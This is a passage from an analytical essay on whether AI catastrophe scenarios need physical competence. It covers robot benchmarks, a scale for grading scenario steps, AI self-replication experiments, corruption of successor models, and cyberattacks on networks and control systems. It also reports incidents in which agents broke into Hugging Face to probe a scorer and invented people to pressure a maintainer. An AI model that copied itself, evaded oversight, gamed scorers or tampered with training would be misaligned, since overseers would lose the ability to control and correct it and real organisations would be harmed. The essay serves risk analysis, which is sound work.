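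Two months later GPT-6 Astra did much better on a different set of tasks. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 runs across 42 simulated two-armed tasks. The best of the 40 publicly listed systems that developers had trained for robots succeeded in 19.3 percent, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 percent with the same controls as Astra. The comparison with the robot-specific systems isn't quite fair, because the language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

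The average also obscures large differences between tasks. Astra succeeded in 60 percent of trials at a task about arranging the largest number, while every robot-specific system succeeded in less than 5 percent. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best robot-specific system did in 59 percent of trials, and it poured liquid into a cup in 4 percent, compared with 42 percent for the best robot-specific system. A laboratory robot would have to do both. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't separate missing physical knowledge from poor perception or awkward controls.

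Models trained in simulation often fail to behave as intended on real machines, a problem that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embodied AI* as a "reality gap". Zhou and colleagues found that, on real hardware, Astra could reliably pick up and put down simple objects but succeeded in only 40 percent of trials overall when it had no examples to follow. Its success rate was 11 percent on simulated tasks that needed precise alignment while moving and turning at once. In Zhang's hardware tests, unsafe movements damaged the equipment.

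Leet and colleagues scored partial progress on six real tasks, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The best model averaged 48.4 percent but rarely finished a task. In 180 attempts to stand two bottles upright, the nine models stood up one bottle 6 times and never managed both. Between July and October 2026, however, the record score doubled about every 54 days. That trend has to flatten, since a score of 48 percent can double only once before it reaches the ceiling, and it rests on four months of data that GPT-6 Astra itself graded from video. Even so, robot scores from early 2026 are outdated evidence of what language models can't do.

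Scores also depend heavily on the tools a model is given. Berman and colleagues gave one model a pointer that it could move over the camera image to learn what lay underneath and how far away it was, and its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 83 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, 26 percentage points more than an earlier system that used the same model. Part of the apparent lack of skill is therefore a lack of suitable tools, which can change quickly.

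*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is the broadest test so far and covers 47 kinds of simulated robot. The model may control the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a separate network to do so. Under conditions close to those of a real robot, with only sensor data and usually one attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent of 456 hard tasks.

| Test | What the model had to do | Best language model | Comparison |
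|---|---|---|---|
| Sharrock and colleagues | Steer a wheeled robot to deliver butter | 40% | People with the same controls: 95% |
| Huang and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, simulated | 82.5% | Best robot-specific system: 74% |
| Huang and colleagues | General manipulation, simulated | 46.7% | Robot-specific systems: 63–66% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 42 two-armed tasks, simulated | 22.5% | Best robot-specific system: 19.3% |
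| Leet and colleagues | Six two-armed tasks on a real robot | 48.4%, with credit for partial progress | Other language models only |
| Wang and colleagues | 456 hard tasks, simulated | 34% | None of the eight systems tested did better |

### Vision-language-action models

Most of the robot-specific systems in these comparisons are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Much like a language model, it treats the image and the instruction as one sequence and predicts what should come next, but its prediction is a movement. For a typical arm, that is seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to rotate it and one for how wide to open the gripper. The arm moves, the cameras send a new image, and the cycle repeats. The network learns from recordings of robots carrying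 out tasks.

Robotics companies often combine a language model, which chooses the next step, such as opening the fridge, with a VLA, which works out how to move the arm. Sharrock and colleagues call the language model the orchestrator and the VLA the executor. The two models divide the work as the engineer and the owner of the boiler do.

Combining a language model with a vision-language-action model (VLA) helps the language model a great deal, though the pair isn't always better than the VLA alone. In Berman and colleagues' kitchen tasks, every language model did far better when it could accept, adjust or replace a VLA's proposed movements than when it moved the arm unaided. But the VLA did better still on its own, because the language models overruled it when they shouldn't have. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded by working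 with it. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found a clearer benefit. With a VLA handling most of the movement, Astra succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, compared with 13 when it worked alone. The VLA's published results suggest that it would have succeeded in about 8 without Astra.

So VLAs do narrow the gap in skill, at least for short tasks that resemble their training. Whether they answer LeCun is less clear. His complaint is that models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and a VLA doesn't have to. Where a world model predicts the next state, a VLA estimates

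$$p(a_t \mid o_t, \ell),$$

the probability of each action $a_t$ given what the cameras show, $o_t$, and the instruction $\ell$. Nothing in that expression says what will happen next. (Zhang and colleagues describe a newer class, world action models, that also predict future images, which is closer to what LeCun wants.) He can fairly reply that a VLA is a set of well-trained reflexes. But reflexes that put the plate on the stove are still physical skill. The skeptical argument assumes that a system without a physical world model can't be physically competent, and for familiar tasks that assumption now looks doubtful. It could still be right about unfamiliar ones. And a VLA may have learned something like a world model along the way, which success rates alone can't settle.

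### Connecting models to machines

Knowledge and skill belong to a system, but actuation depends on what people have connected it to. The same model might have none in a chat window and a great deal in a factory. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, expects the connections to spread quickly. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) explains that giving robots intelligence has so far been slow and laborious, because engineers mostly customise a model for each type of machine. A language model that runs in the cloud isn't tied to one type. If such models become competent controllers, "every robot with an internet connection becomes a potential tool", with no new hardware and perhaps just a software update. He adds that the link would presumably require the user's permission but might also be open to hackers.

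Companies are making it easier to connect AI to physical equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic released an early version of a common standard for linking AI to laboratory and factory equipment. In *Project Fetch*, the model worked out for itself how to connect to the robot's sensors, a step that had taken the employees much longer. Easier connection doesn't make a model less clumsy, so it matters most for equipment that already has a good controller and only needs instructions.

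### When the adviser is wrong

A model that makes mistakes about physical things can still guide someone through a long and difficult job if that person can notice when something goes wrong and report it. Suppose an engineer is talking a homeowner through a boiler repair and tells him to turn a valve the wrong way. He tells her that the needle on the gauge hasn't moved, she corrects herself, and they lose a minute. Now suppose she tells him the boiler is safe to run when its flue is blocked. The flue should carry away the exhaust, which can contain carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. If the house has no alarm, the owner won't know anything is wrong until someone falls ill.

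A simple formula shows how much the person on site can matter. Say the adviser gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and the person notices and fixes a fraction $c$ of the mistakes. If any mistake that remains ruins the job, and mistakes are independent of one another, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With 50 steps, a 5 percent chance of error at each step and nobody to catch mistakes, the job succeeds about 8 percent of the time, as in the earlier arithmetic about takeover plans. If the helper fixes four mistakes out of five, success rises to about 61 percent. Without the helper, the adviser's error rate would have to fall to 1 percent to match this. The helper only needs to recognise when a step hasn't worked and describe what happened, which doesn't require knowing any theory.

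Robot tests show the same pattern. Leet and colleagues found that models rarely got stuck and usually knew how to recover from a failed grasp. When a strong model scored badly, it had usually done something it couldn't undo, like firing a pen lid out of reach or bumping a safe shut before everything was inside. A person standing by could have fixed either mistake in seconds. In a larger study, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of 391 tasks under realistic conditions and 77 percent when it could read the exact state of the simulation and restart without limit. The restarts helped more than the state information.

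People on site also prevent damage. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials with a real four-legged robot, the model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and charged at the glass, but someone stopped it in time. In Sharrock and colleagues' tests, a model trying to photograph some stairs to warn people about them drove over the edge.

A helper is much less useful when the result is invisible or arrives too late, as with the blocked flue. There, an uncaught mistake causes harm directly rather than just spoiling a plan. Bad physical advice is therefore a poor safeguard. It would probably defeat an attacker whose project needs many exact steps and gives no sign of failure until the end. It would do much less to stop one who can test each stage, and it does nothing to prevent accidents. Relying on a helper is also risky for anyone with something to hide, because a person who knows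 enough to catch the adviser's mistakes may also understand the work's purpose and refuse to continue.

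## How to classify a scenario by the physical competence it needs

The heating engineer could have restarted a connected boiler through software, but she needed the owner's hands to open its valves. If nobody had been home, she would have needed a robot. The steps of a catastrophe scenario also differ in whether they need software alone, human hands or a robot, and a simple scale can capture the difference.

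### Routes, steps and grades

Start with a scenario and a stated endpoint, such as mass harm. List the routes by which the scenario could reach that endpoint, and for each route list the steps it can't do without. Then grade each step:

- Grade 0: software is enough, including software that already runs machines.
- Grade 1: people can do the physical part, whether willingly, for pay, under deception or under coercion.
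- Grade 2: only robots or manufacturing that runs without people will do.

A step gets the lowest grade that fits. A robot could deliver a parcel, but so could a courier, so delivery is grade 1.

A route is as demanding as its hardest step, since the route fails if any necessary step fails. A scenario is as demanding as its easiest route, since one working route is enough. Written out, the class of a scenario $S$ for an endpoint $E$ is

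$$C(S,E) = \min_{r \,\in\, R(S,E)} \; \max_{i \,\in\, r} \; g(i),$$

where $R(S,E)$ is the set of routes from the scenario to the endpoint, $i$ is a step on route $r$, and $g(i)$ is that step's grade. Class 0 scenarios are digital, class 1 scenarios are human-mediated, and class 2 scenarios are robot-dependent.

The rule comes from computer security, where analysts draw attack trees to show the ways an attacker can reach a goal. AND gates join the things the attacker must do, and OR gates join the alternatives. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of a burglar who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door to get into an office. He can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard, which costs $30, or by forging a badge, which costs $100. He can get through the door with a forged badge or by following an employee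 in, which costs $80. The cheapest plan is to forge one badge and use it for both, at $100. If he needed a separate badge for each barrier, the cheapest plan would be to distract the guard and follow the employee, at $110.

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its steps, but the skill it requires is only that of its hardest step, because a burglar who can forge one badge can forge two. To find the least skill that any attack requires, analysts therefore rate each attack by its hardest step and take the lowest rating, a measure that *ATM* (2023) lists as "min skill". The formula above is the same measure with physical grades instead of skill levels. It also avoids the problem of the badge, since a step that serves two purposes doesn't change the result by appearing twice.

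A scenario is therefore in class 0 or 1 if at least one complete route has no grade 2 step, and in class 2 if every route has one. Finding an overlooked route can only lower the class, while adding an omitted necessary step can only raise it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, makes a related point about takeover stories. A single detailed story is open to the correct objection that it assumes many specific things, so he looks for paths of the form "A or B or C".

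### A pandemic with different endpoints

Suppose a group tries to cause a pandemic with help from a language model. The endpoint is mass harm, and there are three broad steps (covered in more detail below): planning, laboratory work and release. Planning is grade 0. Laboratory work is grade 1, because trained people can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. Release is also grade 1.

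This route is therefore class 1. Another route might replace the laboratory staff with robots built for the purpose, which would make it class 2. The scenario takes the lower value:

$$\min\{\max(0,1,1),\ \max(0,2,1)\} = 1.$$

It would drop to class 0 only if connected machines could already do everything, including the release.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) records an objection to this threat: making a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that AI cannot supply. If that is right, fewer groups could carry out the attack, so the threat is less likely. The grade stays the same because it is already based on people doing the laboratory work.

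If the endpoint is instead extinction with the AI still running, every route gains a step, because something has to keep the power on and the chips working. No people are left to do this work, so the step is grade 2. Even the easy route is now grade $\max(0,1,1,2) = 2$, and so is the scenario.

*Why They Disagree* records an argument that relies on this step. The argument is that near-future AI can't sustain itself without human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. The claim that AI depends on human infrastructure supports class 2 for this endpoint. The claim that some people would survive needs a separate premise, because the AI's dependence on people doesn't by itself keep anyone alive. A group that wanted everyone dead wouldn't need to keep its chatbot running, and a badly designed AI might not plan for its own upkeep.

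| Endpoint of the pandemic scenario | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Laboratory work and release | 1 |
| Extinction, whether or not the AI survives | Whether the disease could kill everyone, or something would have to reach the survivors | At least 1 |
| Extinction with the AI still running | Keeping power and chips going without people | 2 |

So "AI causes a pandemic" can't be classified until someone states the endpoint. The last row depends on the question of self-sufficient AI, which comes up again later.

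*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a story that shows why the class of a route can differ from the class of a scenario. Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Software and robots then become able to do almost any job, and the most automated companies outcompete the rest. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight supply one another in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People can't stop it, and it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

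The early steps are grade 0 or 1, since software gives the orders and employees do the physical work. The closed loop of robot-run firms is grade 2, so the route as described is class 2. But if the endpoint is permanent loss of control, there might be a route that needs less physical competence, in which people keep doing the physical work under AI management and never regain authority. The section on gradual replacement covers whether people could be stuck in that position.

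### Machines that software already controls

Grade 0 includes some very physical events. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm, a malicious program designed to attack industrial control systems, reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and the plant had to retire them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it as a precedent for cyberattacks by AI. The attackers presumably had to know what would wreck a centrifuge, which is physical knowledge. But they didn't need physical skill, because the plant's own equipment was already spinning the machines and a program only had to interfere with it. (If someone has to carry such a program into a building by hand, that step is grade 1.)

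One reason that calling this "software" is debatable is that people keep the machines working. A power station needs fuel, repairs and staff, so it counts as grade 0 only for as long as it would run unattended or its staff would look after it anyway. An attacker who wants to shut it down tonight can ignore maintenance, but if an AI depends on it for thirty years, maintenance becomes a separate step, which is grade 1 if people do it and grade 2 if nobody is left.

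The other difficulty is that a robot is also a machine under software control. If every connected robot counted as grade 0, grade 2 would gradually disappear as companies installed more robots, and a hacked thermostat and an automated army would get the same grade. A workable rule is that grade 0 applies when the machine is already connected and only has to do the job it already does. A scenario in which a hijacked warehouse robot keeps moving shelves is grade 0, but one in which it has to repair a power line with no people available is grade 2.

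Autonomous weapons are the hardest case to classify. Chin says that AI systems could misuse them without human involvement and cause mass casualties. Under the rule, a strike by drones that an army has already built and connected is grade 0, while replacing the lost drones takes people or an automated factory. A drone that finds and hits a target has physical skill, as a skeptic could fairly object, but its developers supplied that skill. The language model giving the orders would not need it, and the skeptical argument is about what the language model lacks.

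For the same reason, each grade should include the date it was assigned. If Isola is right that any internet-connected robot could become a tool for a language model, some steps that require people today will be grade 0 in a few years.

### Limits of the scale

The grades are ordinal, meaning that they rank steps without measuring the distance between them. A class 2 scenario isn't twice as demanding as a class 1 scenario, and the average class of ten scenarios would be meaningless.

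The route that needs the least physical competence may be very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a takeover has a digital route with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a robot-dependent route with a 1 in 50 chance. The digital route makes the scenario class 0, but the robot-dependent route accounts for nearly all the danger. Anyone who cites a class should therefore name the route that determines it.

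Likelihood is calculated differently. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives a general formula with one operation for combining the steps of an attack and another for comparing attacks. Finding the attack most likely to succeed means multiplying the probabilities of each attack's steps and taking the largest result. In the paper's example, a one-step attack works 7 percent of the time. A two-step attack whose steps work 95 percent and 1 percent of the time succeeds about 0.95 percent of the time, so the one-step attack is more likely to succeed. For AI catastrophes, hardly any of these probabilities are known.

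Grading a scenario only by its hardest step also hides how much work it needs. Paying one courier and staffing an arms industry are both grade 1. Lee objected to secret weapons factories because workers would report them, not because people couldn't do the work. A human-mediated route that needs thousands of people to keep quiet may be less realistic than a robot-dependent route that needs a few machines.

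Finally, the grades cover physical skill and actuation but not physical knowledge. An AI whose part in a class 1 scenario is to advise amateurs in a laboratory has to know a good deal about laboratories. A critic can still argue that its advice would be too poor to help. That argument is about uplift, the difference AI help makes to a person's chance of success, and test results could settle it.

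### How other schemes sort AI catastrophes

Critch and Russell sort AI risks by responsibility and intent. They ask whether one group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm, whether they intended it, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers give six types, from "diffusion of responsibility" to "state weaponization". The scheme covers every case, but as they point out, so does sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They want a scheme that also reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them. Theirs is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but it can't settle the dispute with the skeptics. If criminals build an AI to do harm, the case is "criminal weaponization" whether the AI attacks a power grid through software or helps its owners grow a pathogen.

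Hendrycks and colleagues sort scenarios into four categories by cause, which can be intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI. Malicious use can again be digital or human-mediated. But they also make the point behind the scale when they answer the objection that AI can't yet drive cars or fold clothes. They say AIs that could hack computer systems or create biological weapons would be dangerous "even if they couldn't iron a shirt".

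Chin describes six risks along seven dimensions. The "competency" dimension records whether the harm comes from an AI succeeding or failing at something, not how much physical competence the AI needs. The closest dimension to physical competence is "entity", which records whether humans, AI or both give rise to the risk. It is the only dimension on which his entries for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ. Chin does note in the text that a cyberattack can be entirely digital. He also observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually don't spell out the physical pathway, so someone often has to fill in the steps before a takeover scenario can be graded.

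Chin's survey of earlier work includes a scheme that divides malicious use into digital, physical and political security. The scheme sorts attacks by what they threaten, and software can threaten physical security, as Stuxnet did. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to the idea of the scale. They answer the objection that AI has no body by describing a body as one of several channels of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. But they sort risks by whether AI drives the harm, enables a person to cause it, or is part of a wider organisational failure. A short search found no published taxonomy that sorts AI catastrophes by physical dependence, so the three-class scale is new here, although the rule for combining grades is not.

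The nearest relative in structure is the fault tree that Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew for a takeover by a self-improving AI. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system such as a nuclear plant could fail. Like attack trees, they have AND gates, which correspond to the steps of a route, and OR gates, which correspond to alternative routes. At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree, six conditions must all hold:

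1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting.

None of the six is about how the AI would physically carry out the catastrophe. Containment failure gives the AI a "decisive strategic advantage", defined as enough for world domination, so the step that worries the skeptics is already assumed.

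Where Barrett and Baum don't know whether a failure requires several things to go wrong together or just one, they draw a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggest modelling it both ways. The same approach works for classifying a scenario when a step may or may not be necessary. If nobody knows whether a pandemic could kill everyone without something hunting down the survivors, one can classify the scenario with and without that step, and report both results.

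## Scenarios carried out through software and machines already connected

A program can wipe a company's records or move to a server in another country without anyone touching a machine. Scenarios that begin this way are the worst fit for the claim that catastrophe requires physical competence, because most of their steps happen inside computers. How well the claim applies to them depends on how far the program can go before it needs people's help or hardware it can't get.

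### Copying itself to outside computers

A language model's weights, the numbers that record how strong the connections in its network are, fit in one large set of files. To copy itself, an agent has to get into another computer, transfer the weights and the software that runs them, start the copy and give it instructions. For the agent to keep spreading, the copy has to repeat these steps.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the whole sequence on test machines. Excluding refusals, the freely downloadable Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy of itself in 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models were copying a Qwen model, though, because they had no access to their own weights. In a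 longer run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The researchers used easy targets, each with a simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Outside a test, it would have to find a poorly protected server with chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it. They measured only whether models could copy themselves when told to. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

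Whether copies would spread depends on the same arithmetic as an epidemic. If each copy makes $k$ attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it leaves behind an average of

$$R = kp$$

new copies. The population grows only if $R$ is above 1. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would need four attempts. At 6 percent, the rate for a larger Qwen model at the third machine in a chain, it would need 17. Real targets would presumably push the rate lower still, and defenders can also reduce $k$ by finding copies sooner.

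By copying itself, an AI can at most become hard to switch off. Copying kills no one and takes no authority away from anyone, so the copies would have to do something else to cause a catastrophe. A server's owner might unknowingly keep a copy running for weeks, but for copies to run for decades, someone has to keep making chips.

### Corrupting AI development

AI companies use agents to write code and help develop new models, so an agent could in principle tamper with its own successor. It would have to change something that affects the result, such as the training data or the tests used to choose which version to keep, and whoever checks the work would have to miss the change. The company would then train and release a model with a goal or weakness that nobody there had asked for.

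By itself, this produces a bad model, and any harm depends on what people connect the model to. Training takes buildings full of chips, but the agent doesn't have to obtain them. The company supplies and maintains them willingly because it thinks it is working on its own product, so the agent needs the developers' trust more than their physical help.

The nearest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of linked computers that supports the virtual machines its agents work in. That is only an early step towards corrupting a successor, because the agents would also have had to know which change to training would produce the result they wanted, which is difficult even for researchers.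 They wouldn't necessarily need a plan to seize power, however. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a simpler motive for meddling, which is that training rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem, by whatever means they can find.

### Attacking networks

AISI built a simulated company network to test whether a model could, after an initial break-in, move from one computer to the next and gain control of the ones that matter. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

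This bears on the skeptics' argument that small weaknesses add up over a long plan. If all 32 steps have to work and each is equally reliable, finishing 3 times in 10 implies a success rate of about 96 percent per step ($0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963$), and finishing 6 times in 10 implies about 98 percent. These rates include retries, since the model could repeat a failed step. So mistakes still accumulate, but over 32 steps of this kind they no longer stop the model in most attempts.

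AISI limits its conclusions because the network was small and undefended, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can carry out a long attack on a weak network once it has access, but not how the same model would do against an organisation with competent defenders.

OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking problems, some of which were impossible to solve. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company with customers. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

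METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read a paper suggesting that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into a company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make, which suggests that agents can be very skilled at intrusion and still judge the wider situation poorly. Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

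Another investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That seems fair about containment. The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because nothing the agents were after would have given them lasting power or hurt many people.

AISI had its own incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had live internet access. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so this was not an escape. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm,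 though it says several cases came close. AISI also can't be certain how far the agents believed their actions were part of the test.

The attack on the software project was digital until it needed a person's approval. Many network attacks also need someone's approval at some point. This step requires neither robots nor an understanding of physical objects, but it gives people a chance to stop the attack.

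None of these attacks required a model to predict how an object would move. They are hard to dismiss as evidence of digital competence, and several models have been released since the AISI simulations. An attack confined to computers can cause theft, disruption and bankruptcy, but it is difficult to see how it would kill large numbers of people unless the network controls something that keeps them alive.

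### Machines that already have a controller

The controller of a connected boiler, in its simplest form, measures how far the temperature is from its target and corrects in proportion:

$$u_t = K\,(r - y_t).$$

Here $r$ is the target temperature, $y_t$ is the temperature the sensor reads at time $t$, $K$ sets how strongly the boiler reacts, and $u_t$ is how much heat it supplies. Anyone who can change $r$ from 20 degrees to 30 can make the house unpleasantly hot. The manufacturer's control loop does the sensing and adjusting, which would count as physical skill in a person.

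An attacker needs access to the controller and enough physical knowledge of that particular plant to tell a harmful instruction from a harmless one. Many plants also have mechanical safety devices that no software can override, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, so an attacker who knows what the controller can do may still fail.

How much process knowledge an attack takes depends on what the attacker wants. Stuxnet required a lot because it was meant to wear out the centrifuges at Natanz while the staff saw normal readings. Its makers had to know how the plant had arranged its equipment and which changes of speed would damage the rotors without revealing the sabotage. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. Despite this preparation, the damage was local, and technicians could install replacements.

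Turning equipment off takes much less technical knowledge than destroying it. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers had to learn how the operators' software worked and which switches fed which areas, but not how to wreck a generator. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The attackers had also damaged the remote-control equipment, so the companies had to run parts of the network manually for months.

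Models can now attempt attacks of this type in simulation. AISI's second test network, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure isn't evidence that it lacked physical understanding. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was again undefended, and a simulated plant is much tidier than a real one.

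Vehicles work the same way, in that the engine and brakes already respond to electronic commands. In 2015 two security researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. One car can kill a few people. A fault in software shared by a million cars could kill many more in a single evening, though probably only once, because drivers would stop using them and the manufacturer would shut off the connection. (Hijacked fleets of robots raise similar issues, but how much they could do depends on how many robots there are.)

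Causing mass harm through the power grid would take much more than the Ukrainian attack did. The outage would have to cover a large region and last for weeks, long enough for water pumps, hospitals and food supplies to fail. Crews operating switches by hand would restore power sooner than that unless the attack had destroyed equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. The attacker would also need more process knowledge, because power companies have different equipment and arrange it differently. This somewhat strengthens the skeptics' case. But much of that knowledge is in manuals, diagrams and staff emails, and language models handle text best. An attacker who has already broken into a company can read these documents.

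### Military command and nuclear warning

Armed forces already own machines that can kill on an enormous scale, so the danger from military AI depends mostly on how much authority people give it. If a model could launch missiles itself, the launch would be a grade 0 step, as it is for drones that an army has already connected. If a model only advises a commander, the step is grade 1, because people give the order and carry it out. Both could cause mass harm, but whether nuclear war could cause extinction is a separate question.

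In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an attack would begin with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. If the warning system had controlled the Soviet missiles directly, no one would have had a chance to question its report before launch.

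*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. AI models may still influence those decisions through the assessments and options that reach a leader. The researchers therefore asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts, with different countries in the deciding role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

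The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their average answer. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. A commander who asks a model for advice twice and gets different answers learns not to rely on it, but a model with direct control would act on its first answer.

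In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing heads of state in 21 simulated crises, each lasting many turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly escalated choices that were already extreme. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

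These numbers look irreconcilable with the 2 percent that Jensen and colleagues found, but part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's percentages are per game and theirs are per answer. If a model chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time on each turn, independently, the chance of at least one use in a 20-turn game would be

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

The rest probably comes from the setting. Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent who was also escalating. Deadlines also mattered, since GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game that had a time limit. The language of the prompt can make a difference too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models made the last decision in a scripted conflict, where a nuclear launch would win and the other side couldn't retaliate.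 According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These results don't predict what a model would do in a real crisis, because multiple-choice questions leave out most of what leaders do and the games have no real casualties. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts for comparison. The studies do show that a model's recommendation can change with things that shouldn't matter, which is a good reason not to connect it to a launch system. They also show that if someone connected one anyway, the limits in physical understanding that skeptics point to would offer little protection.

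### Whether people can undo the damage

The best objection to all of these scenarios is that people control the hardware. They can cut a server's power, restore files from a backup and drive to a substation to close a switch. LeCun made a similar argument in 2023 when he said that someone can always turn a program off. The Ukrainian blackout supports him, since it was over by the end of the evening even though the attack was sophisticated and had taken months to prepare.

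But the ability to switch a system off helps only once someone knows they should. OpenAI owned the computers its agents were running on and could have stopped them at any time. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of an alert, but by then the unauthorised behaviour had been going on for three days. Self-copying would make an AI harder to find. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. The copies would be on other people's machines, possibly in countries that don't cooperate with one another.

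Repairing computers also can't undo some of the harm they cause, such as a missile launch or the death of a patient while a hospital's records were missing after an attack. Switching off the system may itself be harmful if a hospital or a power company has come to depend on it.

The objection is therefore weak against scenarios of mass harm, which needs only hours or days, but much stronger against scenarios of permanent loss of control. People who fail to find every copy this month can try again next year, and they make the chips and run the power stations. Software alone can't stop these attempts forever. To stay in control, an AI would need influence over the people who run the hardware, or something to replace them.

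## Scenarios in which people do the physical work

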